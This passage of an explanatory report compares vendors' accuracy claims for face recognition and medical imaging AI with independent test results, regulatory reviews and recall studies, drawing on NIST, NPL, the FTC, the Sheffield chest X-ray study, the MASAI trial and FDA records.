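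More recent results are consistent with that advice. In December 2025 NIST published an explanation of its one-to-many results for eight groups, men and women from each of four regions. For each algorithm, it set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who weren't in the gallery returned a false match. For the algorithm with the 200-fold difference mentioned earlier, this means that roughly 40% of such searches for East Asian women returned the wrong person. For another algorithm, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of East European women.

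Dividing each group's rate by the number of its members in the gallery reduces the 200-fold ratio to about 60. The same adjustment raises the ratio of West African women's rate to East European women's from about 19 to about 50, because the gallery held only 10,675 West African women and 27,994 East European women.

A group can also be a minority in a gallery and still suffer most of the false matches. In another NIST example, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The algorithm wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in ten million. About 180 of 1,000 searches for women outside the gallery return a false match, compared with eight of 1,000 searches for men outside it.

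Large differences between demographic groups also remain in one-to-one matching. NIST set one Innovatrics algorithm to an overall false match rate of about one in 33,000. Pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched in about one in 16,000 comparisons, and pairs of Nigerian women over 65 in about one in 72. The second rate exceeds the industry's 1% line, though for a narrower group than most operators would think to check. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, lists each algorithm's best and worst false match rates across five regions, five age bands and both sexes, so a buyer can look up these differences before signing a contract.

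### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, sold face recognition software for home security systems and smart home panels. It advertised the software as having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". The company also claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that nobody could fool the software with a photograph or a video.

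In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims about bias and spoofing, and that its accuracy claim was false or misleading. The FTC also alleged that the training set contained images of about 100,000 people, and that the company had enlarged it by generating variants of the same pictures. Such variants may help software handle different lighting and angles, but they add little information about how other people look.

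NIST's results made the accuracy claim easy to check. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms for testing, and according to the FTC's complaint they were not among the hundred best. Their error rates also differed by sex and region of birth. NIST's 2019 study had found such differences in most of the algorithms it tested, so any vendor claiming zero bias after that needed unusually strong evidence.

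The complaint cites claims about accuracy ranking and zero bias, but neither came with an error rate or threshold, so they can't be compared directly with test results. IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's order, made final in January 2025, forbids the company to misrepresent its software's accuracy, its performance across groups or its resistance to spoofing. The company must also have "competent and reliable testing" behind any claim about effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias. Each violation of such an order can carry a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

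As the FTC describes it, the order does not require an outsider to do that testing. IntelliVision could comply with good internal tests, which would address concerns about invented claims but not about selective ones.

### The British police database

The UK's Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Police and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches of it each month, usually with a picture from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. The searches use version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID, made by the German company Cognitec. In winter 2023 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to test the software with police use in mind.

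The results appeared two years later, on 4 December 2025. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used, when that person was in the database. This is an excellent hit rate for an investigative tool, but it leaves out searches for people who are not in the database, and those searches can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

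At a lower setting, NPL also found an FPIR of 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

| Person in the picture (not in the database) | FPIR at the lower setting | Searches per 1,000 that return a false match | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 | 1 in 25 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 | 1 in 18 |

The rate was 100 times as high for Asian subjects as for white subjects, and nearly 140 times as high for Black subjects. A single average would have hidden this difference. If 900 of 1,000 such searches were for white people and 50 each for Asian and Black people, the overall FPIR would be about 0.5%. That figure would look respectable, even though more than nine in ten false matches would involve the 100 Asian and Black people.

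The hit rate and the false match rates come from different settings, so combining them would misdescribe the system. The Home Office left the group rates out of its summary and wrote only that the software was more likely to return some groups incorrectly in "a limited set of circumstances", though it published NPL's full report alongside. A government that has bought a system has to defend it, so it has a reason to put the better number first, as vendors do.

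Police added face search to the database in 2013 and last upgraded the software in 2021, so the test is weak evidence about what Cognitec sells now. But the version in use was the only one that affected the people whose pictures police were searching. Two years before the 2021 upgrade, NIST had told owners to measure their own algorithms. The Home Office commissioned NPL's test two years after the upgrade.

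A stricter threshold would have reduced the problem immediately. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had ordered one in 2024, after learning of the bias, but reversed the decision a month later when forces complained of losing investigative leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The forces did lose potential leads, but those percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. To judge the trade-off, police would have needed the hit rate and each group's false match rate at both settings, which NPL's method could supply.

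The Home Office relies heavily on human review. A trained operator must compare the faces, an investigating officer then checks the match, and police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence. These steps will catch some errors. But Grother and colleagues warned in 2019 that, according to research, people compare faces poorly and inconsistently, even with unlimited time, and that their performance varies with the race and sex of both the reviewer and the person pictured. The software also selects the most similar faces among 19 million, so the reviewer sees the strangers who are hardest to rule out.

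The replacement is an Idemia algorithm, which the Home Office chose partly for its performance in the ministry's own tests. NPL also tested it before police began to use it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test reports high search accuracy at settings with no significant variation between groups. This is better practice than before, though the finding holds only at those settings. The ministry plans to monitor the service but leaves later changes to the police as "a matter of operational policy", so forces could face the same choice between leads and false matches again.

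The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operational use in early 2026. It also asked the police inspectorate, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, to examine how forces had used the old one. The Home Office expected the inspection to begin by the end of March 2026 and left publication of the findings to the inspectorate.

### Using the software without testing it

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, including testing the system's accuracy before using it, and that the system had produced thousands of false matches.

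Even if the software had done well in NIST's tests, Rite Aid would still have needed such a test. Because so few of a pharmacy's customers are on its watchlist, most alerts may be false, and staff have to decide on the spot whether to confront a customer. The number of false alarms depends on the store's cameras, the watchlist pictures and the threshold, all of which the operator controls. Rite Aid could have estimated that number cheaply by running the system for a few weeks without acting on the alerts.

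Police investigations in the United States have produced the most serious known harms. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a blurred image from a shop camera to his old driving licence photograph. He was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody. In another case, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail.

Investigative searches often apply no threshold, so they return candidates even when the culprit isn't in the gallery. All of those candidates are wrong, however low the vendor's false match rate is. Police can tell whether a candidate is the culprit only from evidence they collect afterwards. In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone.

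## Medical imaging: results on outside patients

Medicine has no equivalent of NIST's face recognition tests. Hospitals and universities each test whichever products they can obtain, using their own patients and their own definition of a correct answer. Some of the oldest results concern software for reading mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer.

### The first generation of mammography software

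In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, software made by the American company R2 Technology. A radiologist first read the mammogram without the software, then looked again at any spots it had marked. In an encouraging early study in 2000, Warren Burhenne and colleagues collected old mammograms of women who later turned out to have breast cancer. In 115 cases, a panel of radiologists judged that the cancer had been visible enough to call the woman back. The software marked 89 of them, or 77%.

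A mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. About five in 1,000 screened women have cancer, so nearly all the marks a radiologist sees are false, and a correct one is easy to dismiss.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 43 American centres, seven of which introduced the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that change could have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 digital mammograms that radiologists read with such software to 130,000 that they read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

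Neither study randomised anyone, so centres that bought the software may have differed from those that didn't. But Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software, and their sensitivity was lower with it. By then most American screening centres used the software, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, paid extra for it. The laboratory result may have been accurate, but it took 17 years and more than a million mammograms to show that it had not led to better screening.

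### Published algorithms on outside images

Later software relies on deep learning, in which a program learns from examples which features of an image matter. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies that tested such algorithms on data from both the original source and elsewhere. Of 86 algorithms, 70 did worse on the outside data. The drops are on a scale from 0 to 1, so a drop of 0.05 could be a fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.85.

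| Change on outside data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No drop | 16 | 19% |
| Drop of less than 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Drop of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Drop of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

If outside data made no difference, about half of the scores would fall by chance and the other half would rise. The median drop was just under 0.05, which many hospitals could tolerate, but about a quarter of the algorithms dropped by 0.10 or more.

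Most of these algorithms were research projects, and a company selling a product has more reason to make it work on outside data. The review also mixes AUC with other measures, and Yu and colleagues could not pool the results because the diseases and types of scan varied so much. Publication bias may also make the drops look smaller than they are, since researchers whose algorithms failed badly on outside data may never have published those results.

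A good outside result can also be misleading if the test images are easy. Radiology Business reports that the algorithm with the biggest improvement in the review was tested externally on a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between outside performance and the number of images or institutions used to develop an algorithm, so a buyer could not have predicted the drop from the amount of development data.

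### Seven chest X-ray products on the same patients

In May 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a test of seven AI products that hospitals can buy. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues at Sheffield Teaching Hospitals ran them on chest X-rays from 5,235 adults whose family doctors had referred them, for any reason, between July 2020 and February 2021. They used one X-ray from each of a consecutive series of patients, according to *Commercial AI Varies in Lung Cancer Detection*, so cancer was about as rare as in ordinary practice. Specialists had diagnosed lung cancer in 1.6% of the patients. The tumour was visible on the X-ray, at least in hindsight, in 72 patients (1.4% of the total).

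AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* lists the seven products: Annalise Enterprise CXR from Australia, ChestView and TechCare Chest from France, InferRead DR Chest from China, ChestEye from Lithuania, qXR from India and Rayscape CXR from Romania. According to Hall's *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (2026), all seven carry the CE mark, which permits sale in Europe, but only qXR has FDA clearance.

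| Measured against visible, confirmed cancer | Lowest device | Highest device | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (six devices) | 0.80 | 0.94 | none |
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% |
| Accuracy | 58.7% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

The most sensitive device found 56 of the 72 visible cancers and the least sensitive found 15. Chance can't explain a difference that large, though 72 cancers are too few to rank devices whose sensitivities differ by only a few percentage points. Radiologists had identified 43 of the cancers in their reports, most of which were written by seven chest specialists. Three devices found more cancers than the radiologists and four found fewer.

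Every device also raised more false alarms than the radiologists, with between 10 and 2,039 extra. If each extra alarm had led to a CT scan, the hospital would have spent between £1,200 and £244,000 on unnecessary scans, depending on the device.

More false alarms did not always mean more cancers found. The device with the lowest specificity flagged about 41% of the people without visible cancer. Its accuracy and positive predictive value imply that it found about 32 of the 72 cancers, or 44%, so patients with a visible tumour were hardly more likely to be flagged than those without one. A device with an AUC of 0.80 could not perform that badly at any threshold. This was presumably the one device left out of the AUC comparison because it gave only a yes or no instead of a score.

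The devices often flagged different people. Maiter and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.24 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two hospitals with similar patients but different software would therefore send different people for scans.

The makers could object to the scoring, because their products use different labels and the researchers had to decide which outputs counted as reporting a tumour. In one case a device drew a contour around a cancer but labelled it a collapsed segment of lung. In another it labelled two cancerous lumps as an infection. A radiologist who checked the marked area might still have recognised the tumour. For the typical device, about 71% of the false alarms came from wrongly detecting some other disease, which also suggests that part of the trouble was telling one abnormality from another.

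Hall adds that the images came from one hospital and one X-ray system, and that the study tested the software alone, whereas hospitals may use it alongside a radiologist. These are good reasons not to expect the same percentages elsewhere, but they don't explain the differences between the seven devices, which all processed the same images.

English hospitals were already buying such software. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports that in 2023 the government gave 12 imaging networks £21 million to deploy AI, including tools for lung cancer. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments and technology, had concluded that the evidence did not support routine use.

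### Setting makers' figures beside the results

As the imaging company RT Medical points out, the researchers anonymised the Sheffield test's results, so nobody can use them to check a particular maker's claims. A hospital deciding between ChestEye and qXR can see from the results that the choice may matter a great deal, but can't tell which one to buy.

Even if the products were named, differences in threshold would make their results hard to compare. A device with an AUC of 0.88, whose scores for healthy and diseased patients each follow a bell curve, would find about 32% of cancers at a threshold that gives 98.4% specificity and about 79% at one that gives 80%. Changing the threshold alone could therefore move one product across most of the range of sensitivities in the Sheffield test, and a maker's claim of 79% and a hospital's measurement of 32% could both be correct.

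Oxipit has published a sensitivity of 99.8% at a specificity of 28% for its product ChestEye. No device in Sheffield ran at a specificity nearly that low. The setting suits a product meant to report on normal X-rays without a radiologist when it is highly certain, because it must almost never miss anything. Oxipit's *Lung nodule AI comparison* acknowledges that the figure is not directly comparable with a test for lung nodules, since the company's study included other abnormalities. Other claims contain no number to check, such as the Qure.ai chief medical officer's statement to Imaging Technology News (2026) that using such software routinely "will substantially reduce missed diagnoses".

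An earlier test at the same hospital allows a better comparison. Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, ran Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection on 5,722 chest X-rays. The software gives a yes-or-no answer at a fixed threshold. Previously published tests had used 800 X-rays from four collections in South Korea, Germany and the United States. In those tests, sensitivity ranged from 51.1% to 79.1%, and the software raised 0.10 to 0.30 false alarms per image.

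In Sheffield it raised 0.18 false alarms per image. Its sensitivity depended on what counted as a true case:

- 54.5% of the nodules that radiologists had reported
- 60.9% of the cancers that specialists later diagnosed
- 68.0% of those cancers that were visible on the X-ray

All these figures fall within the earlier ranges, so the published results held up on new patients. The paper still reports "considerable underperformance", mainly because only about one alarm in 18 was correct. Three quarters of the 800 earlier X-rays showed a cancerous nodule, compared with 1.6% of patients in Sheffield. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 92% of alarms would have been correct on the earlier X-rays.

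The radiologists' reports were more useful than the software's alarms. If every alarm had led to a CT scan, 999 people would have been scanned and 60.9% of the cancers found. Following the reports would have meant scanning 171 people and finding 66.3% of the cancers.

The three sensitivities differ by more than 13 points although the software and the hospital were the same, which also shows how much a tester's definition can matter. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, a September 2026 comparison of two commercial products, used CT scans to establish what was wrong with each patient. It reports that radiologists could see only 55.4% of the 3,573 abnormalities on the matching X-rays. If a tester counted the rest as misses, even a perfect reader of X-rays would have a sensitivity of 55.4%.

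An outside test also supports the sensitivity reported for software from Lunit, a South Korean company. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2020), co-written by Lunit staff, reported a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 85% for lung nodules, using data from 5,485 people in an American screening trial. Project AIR, a Dutch programme that tests commercial products, later measured a sensitivity of 89% for Lunit's INSIGHT CXR, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Four Out of Seven AI Algorithms Offer Better Lung Nodule Detection*. The radiologists in that test averaged 71%. Lunit may have changed the software or its threshold between the two studies, but a hospital that relied on the company's figure would not have overestimated the sensitivity measured in the later test.

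The results are less clear for Transpara, a mammography product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Before introducing it, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested it on 200 mammograms on which radiologists had found cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports that the hospital expected the software to rate more than 90% of such cases as elevated risk, based on the vendor's benchmarks. It rated 73% as high risk and 19% as intermediate.

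The claim held if "elevated" includes intermediate scores, which brought the result to 92%, but if it means only high scores, the software fell at least 17 points short. In about 80% of cases the software gave a high or intermediate score and also marked the right place, which matters more to a radiologist than the score alone. The centre was right to test the software on its own patients, because many of them have had breast cancer before and treatment changes how the breast looks.

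### Other products, and the companies that declined

Project AIR publishes results under the products' names. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024) tested seven lung nodule products on X-rays from 386 patients at Dutch hospitals, using CT scans to determine who had a nodule. The 17 human readers had a mean AUC of 0.81. Lunit's product reached 0.93, Annalise's 0.90, Oxipit's 0.88 and Milvue's 0.86. The products from Infervision, Siemens Healthineers and Vuno did not differ detectably from the readers.

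Four of these makers also had products in the Sheffield test, where AUCs covered a similar range. The Dutch results look much more favourable, partly because the emphasis is on AUC, which does not depend on the threshold or on how rare the disease is. More than a third of the Dutch patients had a nodule. The human readers also had no clinical information about the patients, which probably lowered their scores.

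The same project tested two products that estimate a child's bone age, which doctors use to assess growth, from an X-ray of the hand. Visiana's BoneXpert and Vuno's Med-BoneAge had typical errors of 0.63 and 0.57 years, compared with 0.68 years for human readers. It is unclear from the abstract which error belongs to which product. Estimating bone age is easier for software than detecting lung cancer because every image has a bone age to estimate and the software does not have to find a rare condition.

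Project AIR can only invite vendors to take part, and eight of the 17 eligible products did not. Diagnostic Imaging reports that several vendors had declined. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* names the products that took part. The companies that refused are not named, so their sales staff never have to explain the decision.

Turnout was even lower among companies that make software for diabetic eye disease. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies to have their software tested on images from 23,724 American veterans. Only five took part, submitting seven algorithms. Measured against the original readings by the veterans' health service, sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. The researchers did not reveal which company had which result. Companies may decline for many reasons, including the work involved, but those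 that expect to do badly have the most to lose from taking part, so the products that outsiders have tested are probably better than the market as a whole.

NIST also relies on vendors to submit software, so in principle it has the same problem. But a face recognition company's absence from NIST's tests is noticeable because its competitors advertise their ranks there. No medical comparison is yet prominent enough for a vendor's absence to be noticed in the same way. van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that radiology departments could require vendors to take part in such comparisons before buying from them.

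Hospitals can also test a product they already have. Voter and colleagues (2021) checked Aidoc's software for bleeding in the brain on 3,605 consecutive emergency head scans at an American hospital. The software found 92.3% of the bleeds, with a specificity of 97.7%. About 10% of the patients had a bleed, so 81% of the alarms were correct. That share is far higher than for any chest X-ray device tested in Sheffield, but bleeds were about seven times as common as visible lung cancer was there. It was still lower than the researchers had expected from earlier studies.

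These products tend to do worse on harder cases. In a Danish test of four chest X-ray tools, sensitivity was generally lower for small findings, and specificity was lower for patients with several abnormalities, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Morton's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* reports that three commercial products did moderately to very well on simple fractures but had limited accuracy on multiple fractures and dislocations. *External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection* (Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found good overall performance that varied significantly with breast density.

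*Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* (2026) compared two commercial systems with two radiologists on routine chest CT scans from 102 patients, who had 353 nodules or masses between them. The systems found 80.2% and 89.2% of these, with more than five false alarms per scan, while the radiologists found 90.4% and 94.3%, with fewer than four. The software was less reliable when a patient had several nodules, so a hospital that treats complicated patients should expect lower accuracy than a vendor's average figure.

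### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for a product comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of Transpara. Fenton and Lehman could only compare centres and radiologists with and without the older software. MASAI randomly assigned women to two groups, so any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from how radiologists read the mammograms.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women entered the trial at four sites. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, the software first scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those with low scores and two read those with high scores, and the software highlighted suspicious areas for them. Swedish public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial.

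Its main question concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. These are often more aggressive than the cancers screening finds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
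|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software helped radiologists find 29% more cancers with no loss of specificity. An earlier analysis found that it also cut their reading work by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The old mammography software had never achieved either result.

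Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial* relays the company's claim that Transpara contributed to a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, but that is a difference of 11 women, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test. The trial supports the claim that hospitals can save a great deal of reading time without missing more cancers. It doesn't establish that the software reduces interval cancers, though that remains quite possible.

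The same caution applies to the company's figure of 27% fewer aggressive cancers. It comes from a comparison of 43 cases with 59, which the researchers present as descriptive.

Part of the rise in sensitivity would have occurred even if no interval cancer had been prevented. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers, so finding more at screening raises it. With 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78.4%. About two thirds of the increase therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, most of which would probably not have caused symptoms within two years.

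Finding those cancers early could save lives, or it could mean treating some women for tumours that would never have harmed them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first possibility because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help to settle this, because if the software mostly found dangerous cancers sooner, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women next time.

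A hospital elsewhere can't assume it would get the same benefit, because the trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI product and fairly experienced radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of many products and research systems, reports an average AUC of about 0.89, but estimates that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. Results can also differ between versions of the same product. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026), the older version of one commercial product gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers.

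England is now running a larger trial, called EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million programme began in November and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it won't relieve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

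### The comparisons that are like for like

The outside tests above covered more than twenty commercial products. Only three, including the X-ray software in Mississauga, have an earlier figure that can fairly be compared with an outside one for the same metric and task. All three read chest X-rays, and each comparison has a weakness. Two performed about as well as the earlier figures suggested, and one did much worse. Three products are too few to estimate how often outside tests confirm makers' figures, especially since hospitals and researchers did not choose the products at random.

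| Product and measure | Earlier figure | Outside test | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississauga X-ray software, sensitivity | 95.9% | 75.2% | The hospital may have counted findings the product does not look for |
| Mississauga X-ray software, specificity | 93.4% | 82.9% | As above |
| Samsung nodule software, sensitivity (Maiter and colleagues) | 51.1% to 79.1% | 54.5% to 68.0% | The earlier range is so wide that it is hard to miss |
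| Samsung nodule software, false alarms per image (Maiter and colleagues) | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.18 | As above |
| Lunit nodule software, sensitivity (Yoo and colleagues; Diagnostic Imaging) | 86% | 89% | The version and threshold may have changed |

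## What device clearances and recalls show

Most hospitals choosing AI software have no fair comparison of the maker's accuracy figures with an independent test. They can usually find out whether a regulator has allowed the product to be sold and whether the maker has recalled it. Both facts are useful, but neither measures how accurate the product is.

### What a 510(k) clearance requires

A company applying for 510(k) clearance picks a device already on sale, called the predicate, and argues that its new device is substantially equivalent. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The law, as quoted in FDA guidance, requires clinical data only "if deemed necessary". The FDA may request only the information it needs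 to judge equivalence, and must consider the least burdensome way for the company to supply it.

Makers of image-reading software can often meet this standard with a retrospective test, running the program on stored scans from patients whose diagnosis is known. A prospective test, on new patients, can also show how well the software works on poor scans and how doctors respond to its alarms in ordinary work, but it costs more and takes longer. "Unfortunately, it's not required, and so people don't do it," Tinglong Dai told MedTech Dive. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a registered trial.

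*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers the public records of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Of these, 97.1% had reached the market through 510(k). According to the records, 505 devices had a clinical performance study and 218 had none. The records were unclear for the other 180. Only 53 of the 505 studies could be identified as prospective, and the records did not give the design of 259.

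The records gave a sensitivity for only 183 devices. Sensitivity doesn't apply to some of the others, such as those that sharpen images. But for many products, a hospital that measured sensitivity itself would have no official figure to compare it with. The predicate may also have been poorly tested, and Windecker and colleagues note that FDA rules allow a company to use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

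Clearance does impose real requirements on manufacturers, however. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have assessed the risks themselves and planned their own monitoring after sale. The company argues in *Closing the AI innovation gap* that slower access to such tools harms American patients, and that it never meant to reduce safeguards.

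In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency looked back at all the products it had cleared over several years under one code for detection software. Its reviewers had put every application on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software.

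The FDA was defending its own role and chose which product code to cite, so the same may not be true of all radiology software. But if experienced companies regularly submit tests that a reviewer finds inadequate, buyers have good reason to want someone outside the company to check them. Reviewers work mainly from the manufacturer's evidence, so they are more likely to notice a badly designed study than to discover that the software does worse at a hospital the study left out.

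### CE marking and the published evidence

A notified body, usually a private organisation approved by a national authority, checks the manufacturer's file before most imaging AI can carry the CE mark. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence for every product and monitoring once it is on sale. On paper, this is stricter than 510(k). But the evidence is not public, so a hospital can often rely only on published research.

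Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, collected papers on 173 CE-marked products from 90 vendors and sorted the papers into six levels. Levels 1 and 2 cover technical performance and the accuracy of the software alone. Level 3 covers whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the software, level 4 whether treatment changes, level 5 whether patients do better, and level 6 whether the benefits to society justify the cost.

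| Best published evidence for a product | 2020 (100 products) | 2023 (173 products) |
|---|---|---|
| No peer-reviewed paper | 64% | 34% |
| Levels 1 and 2 only | 18% | 35% |
| At least one paper at levels 3 to 6 | 18% | 31% |

Two thirds of the products had some peer-reviewed evidence in 2023, compared with about one third in 2020. Products tended to gain evidence with time on the market. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, while roughly half of the newly listed products had none. Antonissen and colleagues placed only ten of the 421 papers added since 2020 at level 5, which covers effects on patients' health.

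Judging by their authors, funding and disclosures, 45% of the newer papers were independent of the vendor, compared with 49% of the older ones. This difference could be due to chance. A paper can still be accurate when the vendor was involved, as the study that Lunit staff co-wrote seems to have been.

The 45% is a share of papers, and researchers write far more about some products than others. Lunit's products had 29 of the newer papers, while about 20 vendors had none. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* counted by product instead, and found that seven of the 21 products it reviewed had independent peer-reviewed publications. Most of the evidence for certification came from the vendors.

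### Two studies of recalls

If regulators allow weak products onto the market, some of the faults should be discovered later. Companies nearly always start recalls voluntarily, although a recall in the United States concerns a product that the FDA considers to violate the law. A recalled product may need only a correction, so hospitals do not necessarily stop using it.

Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 events. Of these events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 involved delays or loss of function, and most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards.

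They also found that 43.4% of the events came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. This may be partly because many AI devices were new, so any recall had to be early. But their estimates of how long devices went without a recall account for this and still show more recalls early on. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, and about 1.5% a year did over the next two.

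The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for other devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This is the finding most relevant to vendors' claims. If companies recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, for example, this ratio would mean that they recalled about 10% of those without it.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a weaker result in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a later study of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued. They estimated the hazard of recall, which is the rate at which companies recall devices they have not already recalled.

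| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recalls counted until | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| What they modelled | Whether a device had any recall | Time from authorisation to recall |
| What they adjusted for | Type of company, year of clearance, medical specialty | Hardware, medical specialty, reported problems and other features, but not type of company |
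| Main result on evidence | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) for no reported validation | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) for missing information about a clinical study |

Ren and colleagues report that missing study information was associated with more recalls, but the interval around their estimate includes 1, which would mean no difference. They had decided to count an association if it had at least an 80% probability of running in the direction they found, a lower bar than most medical research uses. For a typical device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems, they estimate a 3.7% risk of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, though both estimates are very uncertain.

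The studies disagree less than these ratios suggest. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.5% of those without one. The unadjusted odds ratio is about 3.1, close to Lee and colleagues' figure, so most of the difference between the studies' ratios seems to come from the statistical model.

Hardware is one likely reason. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. If makers of scanners and monitors are also less likely to report a clinical study, faulty equipment may have caused some of the extra recalls that Lee and colleagues linked to missing validation.

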